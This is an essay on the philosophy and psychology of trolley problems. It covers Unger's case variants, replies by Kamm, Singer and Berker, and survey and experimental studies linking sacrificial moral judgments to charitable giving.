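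### Four options instead of two

In Unger's Switches and Skates, an empty runaway trolley is heading for six people trapped on the track. You can do one of four things:

| What you do | Who dies | How many of the six you save |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The six | None |
| Change switch A, which sends the trolley down a branch | Three people trapped on the branch | Six |
| Change switch B, which sends a light trolley with two heavy passengers into the runaway | The two passengers | Six |
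| Start a heavy man's skates by remote control, which rolls him in front of the trolley | The skater | Six |

You choose the skater. Unger reports that most people think you acted well.

The Heavy Skater is the same story without the two switches. You can let the six die or roll the skater in front of the trolley, and you roll him. Most people say that you did something terribly wrong, especially if they have not seen the longer version. Yet you do the same thing to the same man for the same reason, and the only difference is that you lack two options that you didn't take in the longer version. Unger says that when people consider the two cases side by side, they all agree that your conduct is morally the same in both. A Preservationist who wants to keep all these reactions must hold that rolling the skater is right in the longer case, wrong in the shorter one, and morally the same in both.

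The reversal depends on which options are available. If you can use switch A or the skater but not switch B, most people still condemn you for using the skater. The order of the cases also matters, because people who have just judged one case tend to judge the next one the same way. Unger allowed for this by presenting the cases to different people in different orders.

Unger considers two explanations for why extra options change people's judgments. On the Liberation Hypothesis, the extra options free people from a distortion, so that they respond to what matters, which is how much harm people suffer. On the Fanaticism Hypothesis, the extra options disorient people, so that they become obsessed with reducing the harm and forget that they may not treat the skater this way. To help decide between them, Unger changes the story so that the trolley crushes only the skater's foot. Most people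 still condemn this when there are two options and approve of it when there are four. Unger finds it hard to believe that only a fanatic would crush someone's foot to save six lives.

That seems right about feet, but someone who would take a stranger's foot to save six people may have a good reason not to kill the stranger. In another version, each option injures or kills exactly one person, and most people approve of choosing the smallest injury, so they are not simply counting victims. They may still be ranking the injuries and picking the least bad, as the Fanaticism Hypothesis predicts.

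### The man in the yard

In each case of Unger's second comparison, you have only two options. In his Trolley case, a version of the Bystander case, you turn a trolley away from six people and onto a track where it kills one. Most people approve. In the Yard case, you save the six by sending a second, empty trolley into the first. Both trolleys derail, roll down a hill and across a road, and kill a man asleep in a hammock in his own yard. Most people disapprove, although one person dies and six live in both cases.

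Unger attributes the difference to *projective separating*, in which we mentally sort people into separate situations and treat a danger as a problem only for the people in one of them. The man in the hammock seems to have nothing to do with trolleys, so making him suffer for other people's problem seems unfair. The extra options in Switches and Skates have the opposite effect. A switch connects the three people on the branch with the six. The two passengers ride on the same network of tracks, and the skater, like them, is heavy and on wheels. By the time readers reach the skater, he seems to be part of the same emergency.

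Unger uses the Small Missile to test whether people object to the Yard because the victim is on his own property. The army accidentally launches a missile towards the six, and you can divert it onto the man in his yard, which will also destroy his house. Most people approve of diverting it. Unger thinks a missile high in the air doesn't seem to belong to anybody's situation in particular, so people see it as a danger to everyone below.

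But Kamm's principle about redirecting threats gives the same verdicts without appealing to mental sorting. In the Trolley and the Small Missile, you turn the danger itself away from the six. In the Yard, you cause a crash that saves them, and the wreckage kills somebody. This is much more like setting off a bomb that drives the trolley away but kills a bystander, which her principle forbids. A better test of Unger's explanation would put the sleeping man on a nearby track and have the wreckage kill him there. If people still disapproved, his separateness from the six would not be what troubled them.

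Switches and Skates is much harder for Kamm to explain, because her principle forbids using the skater whether there are two options or four.

### Why throwing away the letter seems acceptable

To find out why people excuse those who don't give, Unger changes one feature at a time. In the CB Radios, the wounded trespasser is ten miles away and asks for help by radio, and most people still condemn the motorist who refuses. In the Bungalow Compound, you are on holiday in Haiti when UNICEF's letter arrives, and some of the children your donation would help are just over the wall. Most people still think you may throw the letter away. So distance doesn't seem to explain why people condemn the motorist but excuse those who don't give.

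Unger's explanation is that the trespasser's need is conspicuous, while the children's need sets off the futility thinking that he also blames for our reactions to theft. He thinks we come to see the children mainly as members of an overwhelming group, whereas conspicuous need makes us think about the people themselves. In the African Earthquake, an earthquake has struck thousands of villages, and you steal a billionaire's jet to fly medicine to one where you once lived. You know these villagers well and have seen what they need, and the jet carries the medicine directly to them. Most people still disapprove. Unger thinks this is because you have learned from your radio how many other villages are suffering, so the needs of your own no longer stand out.

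Projective separating may strengthen the effect by making a child's diarrhoea seem like a problem for the child's family and country, and our savings seem like part of a different situation.

Futility thinking damages the ordinary view more than the other explanation does, because few people would defend such thinking once they noticed it. Many would, on reflection, defend the idea that we shouldn't drag a sleeping man into somebody else's emergency.

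Futility thinking may not be the whole explanation. In the Bungalow Compound, UNICEF sends such letters every month. People may excuse you because they think a gift would be futile, or because they think nobody can be expected to answer every appeal. The second reason is much more respectable, as Timmerman's story of Lisa and the endless ponds shows.

### Kamm's replies

Unger bases his statements about what "most" people think on asking students, colleagues and friends "informally and intermittently". He asked a research psychologist to design proper experiments, but no graduate student wanted the project. He places little weight on any single report and relies on the overall pattern.

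Kamm responded to Unger in *Rescue and Harm* and in *Grouping and the Imposition of Loss*. In the second, Kamm denies having some of the reactions that Unger describes. Unger says people think you may redirect a rolling bomb away from five people towards one, but may not start a stationary bomb rolling away from the five if it will kill one. Kamm would allow both, because the stationary bomb is itself the threat to the five. Unger offers this contrast as evidence of "protophysical thinking", a habit of giving moral importance to whether something was already moving, but if careful readers don't draw the contrast, he has nothing to explain.

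She also argues that people can consistently forbid an act in one context and permit it in another, because the other available options are part of the context. In her own example, a bystander may topple a man in front of a trolley only because the bystander would otherwise permissibly kill him with it. Kamm calls the principle behind this judgment the Principle of Secondary Permissibility.

This answers the general charge of inconsistency, but Kamm acknowledges that it doesn't justify using the skater. Toppling the man spares him something worse, but the skater would have been unharmed under every other option in Switches and Skates. The extra options therefore give him no reason to prefer being rolled onto the track.

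Kamm compares Unger's technique to *framing*. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often choose differently when the same outcomes are described in different words. Unger's extra options may similarly lead readers to look for the least bad of three ways of killing people to save the six, and to forget to ask whether it is permissible. If so, readers would be mistaken to approve of using the skater and right to condemn it in the shorter case.

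Unger could fairly reply that a choice between only two options is also a frame, so neither side should be very confident about the skater. But this uncertainty has little bearing on UNICEF's letter, because a donor doesn't have to use anybody's body to save the children. Unreliable judgments about killing are at most weak evidence that people are also wrong about giving.

The philosopher David Lewis took a third view in a review of Unger's book. He agreed that grouping and protophysical thinking explain people's reactions but denied that these factors are morally irrelevant. Kamm denies that they explain the reactions. To answer both, Unger must show that these factors produce our judgments and that they are morally irrelevant.

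### Singer and the brain scans

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, gives a different reason for distrusting judgments about cases. Philosophers had spent decades looking for a principle that permits turning the trolley but forbids pushing the man in the Footbridge case, and Singer thinks no such principle exists. One popular proposal is that pushing the man uses him as a means. But suppose the side track loops back to the five, and a large man on the loop will stop the trolley with his body. Turning the trolley then uses him as a means too, and Singer says most people would still turn it.

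Singer relies on an early brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, published in 2001. Greene suspected that the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses a strong emotion that the thought of throwing a switch does not. In each of two experiments, nine volunteers answered more than fifty questions while lying in a scanner. The researchers classed a dilemma as "personal" if the act would seriously injure particular people other than by deflecting an existing threat onto them.

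Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that researchers associate with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning. People who approved of harming someone in a personal dilemma took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer, while people who disapproved took 5.0. Greene took the delay to mean that those who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction.

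Singer adds an evolutionary explanation, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We judge the two trolley cases differently because pushing somebody arouses a strong emotion and throwing a switch does not.
2. We have this emotion because, for most of human history, people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or stone.
3. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing someone was possible a million years ago or became possible only in the last two centuries.
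4. So the difference in our reactions gives us no reason to think that the two acts differ morally.

Singer concludes that we should turn the trolley and also push the man, because five deaths are worse than one. He accepts that this comparison may itself be an intuition, but he considers it a rational one, because natural selection would not have given us an equal concern for all strangers.

If Singer is right, Gabbard no longer has to explain why a rescuer may use your bulldozer but not your body to stop a trolley. But he would have to accept that the rescuer may use either, which most people who approve of turning the trolley find hard to believe.

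### Whether the science does any work

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, criticises both the study and Singer's use of it. The response times came from very different dilemmas. One asks whether you may push a hated boss off a building to get him out of your life, and another whether you may hire a man to rape your wife so that she will appreciate your comforting her. If nearly everyone rejects such proposals at once, these answers lower the average time for disapproval without showing that anyone who approves of pushing the man in the Footbridge case must overcome an emotion. Berker says that researchers should have compared the two answers to each question and averaged the differences. He concludes that the data, correctly analysed, do not confirm Greene's prediction about response times.

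In a later study by the same group, activity in one area associated with emotion predicted approval of personal harm, so reason and emotion were not as neatly opposed as Greene had suggested. Berker also notes that the volunteers considered a driver who could steer the trolley, whereas Singer describes a bystander at a switch. The difference matters to anyone who agrees with Thomson that the driver may turn the trolley but the bystander may not.

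The definition of a "personal" dilemma raises a further problem for Singer. It excludes cases in which someone deflects an existing threat, and many philosophers think turning the trolley is permissible because it does exactly that. So even if the scans show that people react differently to the two groups of cases, they may be reacting to a morally important difference.

Berker's main objection would apply even to a perfect experiment. He argues that attempts to draw moral conclusions from the brain scans either make a bad inference, for example that a judgment is unreliable simply because an emotion caused it, or rely on a moral claim about which features of a case matter. If they rely on a moral claim, that claim supports the conclusion without the scans. The third step of Singer's argument is a moral claim of this kind. We don't need a scan to know that the Footbridge case involves pushing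 a man at close range. If closeness is the only important difference between the two cases and doesn't matter morally, we should judge them alike, whatever happens in our brains.

Singer had partly anticipated this. He wrote that Greene's data alone could not prove any moral view right or wrong, and that a moral argument was also needed. But once we set the data aside, his opponents can reply that closeness is not the only difference between the cases, since the man on the footbridge is used to stop the trolley and faced no danger until somebody pushed him. Singer's evolutionary account doesn't answer this reply, though his loop case challenges part of it.

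Our evolutionary history could also undermine a judgment that Singer needs. Our ancestors faced emergencies like a child drowning a few feet away, but not ones like a child dying of malaria on another continent. Singer would conclude that we should stop discounting the distant child, but someone else could conclude that evolution has made us exaggerate our duty to the near one. We reject the second conclusion because we are sure that the child in the pond matters, a moral conviction we held before we learned anything about evolution.

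Greene has continued to defend the general approach. According to Lillehammer in *The Trolley Problem*, he argues that research on trolley cases has revealed patterns in moral thinking that do not survive critical scrutiny. In the same volume, Guy Kahane and Jim Everett object that some of the answers psychologists call "utilitarian" have little to do with utilitarianism, the view that we should do what most increases everyone's well-being. They argue that we can't infer how people think about other parts of morality from their approval of killing one person to save five. If they are right, a person who would push the man off the footbridge isn't necessarily more inclined to think that affluent people must give.

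### Risk and realism

Barbara Fried objects to the cases themselves rather than to people's reactions to them. Trolley cases usually involve a few options, and exactly what each will cause is stipulated. Fried thinks philosophers have given these cases far too much attention, and she has written of the "intellectual hegemony of the trolley problem". In ordinary life, people seldom choose between certain deaths. They drive, build factories and approve medicines, all of which expose many people to small risks. A principle about when we may kill an identified man on a side track doesn't settle how much risk we may impose on thousands of people.

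Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, also writing in Lillehammer's volume, reply that imposing a risk on someone is itself a kind of harm, and that innocent people have a right against it, though other considerations can override that right. They think the distinction between using people and harming them as a side effect can therefore apply even when nobody knows what will happen. In his chapter, William FitzPatrick defends turning the trolley in the Bystander case by appealing to reasonable rules for sharing the risk of death in public places.

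These replies show that trolley cases can include risk, but they don't remove Fried's objection to moving directly from the switch to public policy. A tax for foreign aid imposes a fairly certain loss on many people in return for uncertain benefits to others, and its effects depend on what governments and other donors do next. Gabbard assumes that if destroying Bob's property at the switch is permissible, such a tax is too. The certainty of the trolley case makes that inference look easier than it is.

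Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, argue that critics who call trolley cases unrealistic misunderstand their purpose. They say philosophers most often use a fanciful case to test a particular belief, as a clinical trial tests a drug. A trial doesn't reproduce a doctor's conversation with a patient, but its results can still improve the treatment. Extreme cases can also make a mistake easier to see. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it is empty. Many people see no reason to switch to the remaining door. The advantage of switching becomes obvious if there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight empty ones.

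Their main example of a useful case is Bob's Bugatti. Many people believe that large sacrifices for strangers are admirable but never required. Nearly everyone also thinks that Bob must give up his vintage car, and with it his retirement savings, to save one child on a railway line, so the belief is false as it stands. The case can show this even though almost nobody will ever face Bob's choice.

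This is a good defence of the way they use the case, and the judgment about Bob is much firmer than the judgment about the skater. But a counterexample shows only that a general belief has at least one exception. Singer also uses Bob as an analogy for people who ignore aid agencies, and an analogy depends on how closely the two situations match. Stoner and Swartwood themselves warn against treating an imaginary case as a model for a real decision, as people do when they infer from a story about a ticking bomb that governments should be allowed to torture. A reader who accepts that Bob must throw the switch therefore knows that people can be morally required to give up a fortune, but still has to ask whether this is required of people who could save another child every month.

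## What psychological studies show about turning the trolley and giving

Unger gathered people's reactions informally, and Gabbard gave no source for his figure of roughly 90% who think the bystander may turn the trolley. Psychologists have measured such reactions more carefully. They have also studied whether people judge losses of money the same way as deaths, and whether people who would sacrifice one person to save several are more generous to distant strangers.

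### How many people would turn the trolley

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. The visitors saw three cases in random order and chose what a man standing nearby should do. On average across the 42 countries, 81% chose to turn the trolley in the Bystander case. In the loop case that Singer discussed, where one man's body stops the trolley, 72% chose to turn it, and 51% chose to push the man in the Footbridge case. The three cases ranked in this order in every country.

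These results make Gabbard's figure look somewhat high. They also support Singer's report that most people would turn the trolley onto the loop, although the drop from 81% to 72% suggests that some people object to using the man's body.

The visitors were not typical of their countries. Of the about 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. The size of the majority also varied by country. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice the one than people in China or Japan, and acceptance was generally higher in countries where people can easily make new friends (a correlation of 0.67 for the Bystander case). Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that would make them seem untrustworthy. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance in a horticultural population in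 Nicaragua, so the majority isn't confined to young internet users.

The website's question was what the man *should* do, not what he *may* do, so 81% might understate how many people accept Gabbard's premise. The difference is probably small. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2013) gave volunteers a version of the Bystander case in *Your Money or Your Life*, and 85% said that turning the trolley was not wrong, while 80% said that the man should turn it.

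Philosophers are more divided. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked them what one ought to do at the switch. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 63% of 1,736 respondents favoured switching and 13% favoured not switching. Many of the others were undecided, found the question unclear or thought it had no correct answer, and a few wrote in that switching is permissible. Of those who chose one of the two main answers, about 83% favoured switching, close to the public's figure. Thomson's change of mind has not persuaded most other philosophers. In comparable groups from 2009 and 2020, support for not switching rose only from 8% to 12%. Philosophers are much more reluctant than Awad's visitors to push the man off the footbridge. PhilPeople reports that 22% favoured pushing him and 56% opposed it.

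So perhaps 80 to 85% of people accept the first premise of Gabbard's argument.

### From lives to money

Gabbard infers that if Bob may kill you to save five people, he may also destroy your possessions to save them. Gold, Pulford and Colman tested whether people's judgments change when the trolley threatens something other than lives. They recruited 546 unpaid volunteers, mostly British, online and through university mailing lists. Each volunteer read one story about a runaway trolley in a mine. The trolley threatened five miners with death or injury in some stories, and five rucksacks containing phones and laptops in others. A visitor named Peter could turn it onto one miner or rucksack, or push one miner or rucksack off a bridge to stop it.

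A second study, with 386 volunteers, replaced the trolley with a faulty camera that is about to show five naked sauna guests on the internet. Peter can switch the broadcast to one guest in another sauna, or push a sixth person in front of the lens. Depending on the version, exposure costs each victim a £10,000 contract, a job, great distress or, because of religious extremists, their life. The percentages are of people who said that Peter's act was not morally wrong:

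| Story and loss | Redirecting the threat | Pushing one into its path |
|---|---|---|
| Mine: death | 85% | 18% |
| Mine: loss of legs | 86% | 23% |
| Mine: broken legs | 89% | 28% |
| Mine: severe bruising | 83% | 14% |
| Mine: damaged property | 92% | 70% |
| Sauna: death | 64% | 20% |
| Sauna: loss of a job | 70% | 43% |
| Sauna: loss of £10,000 | 78% | 33% |
| Sauna: emotional distress | 50% | 22% |

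In the mine case, what the trolley would destroy hardly affected whether people approved of redirecting it. That helps Gabbard, because it suggests that people don't accept redirection only as a desperate measure for saving lives. The sauna results help him less. Peter again kills one person to save five by moving a switch, but only 64% excuse him, so approval seems to depend partly on the story.

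The study does not test Gabbard's inference directly, because the one and the five always face the same kind of loss. Peter wrecks one rucksack to save five rucksacks, whereas Gabbard's Bob wrecks your possessions to save five people. People who accept the first exchange would probably also accept the second, since it achieves far more. Gabbard's step from lives to possessions therefore probably matches what most people would accept.

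Gabbard's next step, from destroying property to using it, is more doubtful. The best evidence for it is that 70% of people would let Peter push a rucksack into the trolley's path, whereas no more than 28% would let him push a miner. People apparently distinguish belongings from persons, as Gabbard wanted to do with his bulldozer example. But approval still fell from 92% to 70% when the rescue depended on the rucksack, so some people object even to using property as a means.

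Only 33% would let Peter push somebody who then loses £10,000, but Peter uses the victim's naked body to block the camera, and the victim loses the contract as a result. A tax takes money without using anyone's body, so this finding isn't evidence against compulsory aid. To test Gabbard's argument properly, researchers would have to ask about taking one person's money to buy something that saves other people's lives, as in Unger's case of the accountant who robs a billionaire for UNICEF.

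In *Do as I say, don't do as I do* (2015), the same three researchers set up trolley problems in a laboratory with economic incentives and real consequences for other people. They found that differences in moral judgment did not translate into differences in decisions. People may therefore say that it matters how a loss comes about but ignore this when they act. This is a reason not to predict support for an actual aid tax from answers about imaginary trolleys, though it doesn't show whether the judgment or the decision is the better guide to morality.

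### Whether people who would push the man also give more

Utilitarians think we should push the man off the footbridge and also give a great deal to strangers. Psychologists therefore often call the decision to push "utilitarian", which suggests that people who make it are especially concerned about everybody's welfare. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) tested whether they are in four online studies of Americans. The studies used the Footbridge case and others like it, in which somebody must use direct violence against one person to save several, but not the Bystander case.

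In their second study, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus that they could give anonymously to a charity for people in the developing world. Their employer would double whatever they gave. The average gift was $36. People who more often endorsed the sacrifices gave slightly less, but the correlation (−0.12) accounts for less than 2% of the variation in giving. It was stronger (−0.18) in dilemmas where the killing would also save the participant, and close to zero (−0.04) when only other people would benefit, as in the Footbridge case.

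The third study asked 190 people about real duties. Following Singer, the researchers first described a child whom a passer-by could easily save from drowning, then asked whether it is wrong not to donate to children in poor countries. They also asked what well-off Westerners owe to people in poor countries and to future generations. People who thought these duties were strong gave much more of an imaginary bonus (0.49). Willingness to sacrifice one person to save several predicted neither these beliefs nor the gifts.

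In the fourth study, 232 people could give away part of a real bonus of up to one dollar. They gave 36 cents on average, and 41% gave nothing. Endorsing the sacrifices again did not reliably predict how much they gave. Neither did their views on whether it is wrong to keep money that could help others, or their scores for psychopathic traits, so gifts this small may be too crude a measure of generosity.

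In three of the four studies, Kahane and colleagues also found that people who endorsed the sacrifices tended to score higher for psychopathic traits. In the first study, they were also more tolerant of an executive who padded an expense account. Some people may be willing to push the man because harming him troubles them less, not because they care more about the five.

### Two attitudes or one

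Kahane and colleagues developed this idea in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), which introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. People rate their agreement with its nine statements from 1 to 7. Five statements measure *impartial beneficence*, or concern for everyone's welfare without special favour to oneself or one's own group. One of these, quoted in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when one could donate it to causes that help people effectively. This is nearly Singer's conclusion. The other four measure *instrumental harm*, the willingness to harm innocent people for a better result.

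The two scores were independent in the general population. People with more empathy tended to score higher on beneficence and lower on harm. Among moral philosophers, however, the two scores were closely associated, as one would expect of people who have studied utilitarianism, since a single principle supports both attitudes. The association among philosophers doesn't show that either attitude leads ordinary people to the other.

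Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, defended the older interpretation in seven studies. They confirmed that philosophers who call themselves utilitarians or consequentialists are especially likely to endorse sacrifices. They also replicated many of Kahane's findings when they analyzed ordinary people's answers in the usual way. But they argued that this analysis confuses two possible reasons for approving of pushing, concern for the five and indifference to harming the one.

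To separate these, they used a method called process dissociation. It compares dilemmas in which a harm does enough good to be worthwhile with matching dilemmas in which it does not. Let *W* be the proportion of worthwhile harms that a person rejects, and *P* the proportion of pointless harms. The method then calculates a utilitarian score *U* and a deontological score *D*, which represents resistance to causing harm as such:

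*U* = *P* − *W*

*D* = *W* / (1 − *U*)

Suppose Ann rejects 50% of the worthwhile harms and 90% of the pointless ones. Her *U* is 0.4 and her *D* is about 0.83. Carl rejects only 10% and 20%, so his *U* is 0.1 and his *D* is about 0.11. Carl would seem more utilitarian on the usual analysis because he accepts worthwhile harms far more often than Ann, but he pays much less attention to how much good they do.

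Conway and colleagues found that antisocial people resemble Carl, in that their antisocial traits predicted less reluctance to cause harm but not more concern for results. Ordinary people's willingness to sacrifice one person to save several also reflected a moral concern to minimise harm.

This corrects the impression that people who would push the man are mostly callous, but it doesn't show that they are more willing to give. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* had already pointed out that preferring five lives to one in an emergency requires no sacrifice of one's own. It also doesn't require treating distant strangers like friends, since everyone on the track is equally near. Kahane and his colleagues still found that pushing was unrelated to generosity when they controlled for psychopathic traits.

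More recent work has not settled the question. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) used a Chinese version of the Oxford scale and reports how consistently people answered the items, with 1 as the maximum. Consistency was 0.79 for beneficence, 0.86 for harm and 0.89 for the whole scale. If the two attitudes had been unrelated, the figure for the whole scale should have been only about 0.7. So in this sample, people who favoured impartial giving also seem to have been more willing to accept harm. That may be a real difference between populations, or it may only mean that some people agree with most statements.

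There is even less evidence about what people with these attitudes actually give. *To give or not to give, and to whom?* (2025), a study of organ donation, says there is limited data on whether utilitarian tendencies predict willingness to donate organs after death, and that the data on instrumental harm is especially limited.

Most of this research concerns the Footbridge case, whereas Gabbard and Unger begin with the Bystander case. Someone who would turn the trolley but not push the man counts as rejecting sacrifice in Kahane's studies, although that person accepts everything Gabbard's first premise requires. A study of the Bystander case might not find a strong link with generosity either, because if four people in five would turn the trolley, they will include most of the generous people and most of the ungenerous ones.

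### Why a weak link would not refute either argument

Unger argues that people who may turn the trolley must also give, and Gabbard argues that others may take money from them. Neither predicts that people who approve of turning the trolley already accept these conclusions. Unger wrote his book because he thought most of them did not. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* puts the median amount given to charity in Britain at £168 a year, when the median salary was about £27,000. Most British volunteers accept turning the trolley, so many people who accept it give very little. Unger would call that a moral failure and his critics would say the two cases differ, but a correlation between approving of turning the trolley and giving cannot show who is right.

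People who think it wrong to be cruel to dogs may be no less likely than others to eat pork from factory farms. That would be evidence about how people form their opinions, but not about whether cruelty to pigs is different. Similarly, people may accept turning the trolley and reject a duty to give because they have never compared the two, because giving would be expensive for them, or because they have noticed a difference that matters. Only the last would be a reason to doubt Unger's argument, and we would have to examine the difference to know whether it was a good reason.

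A strong link between the two opinions would not support the arguments either. Perhaps some people care more about how many lives are saved, and so favour both turning the trolley and giving to famine relief. They could hold both opinions without either one justifying the other. Singer's own argument would be unaffected, since it relies on the drowning child and not on whether anyone may turn a trolley.
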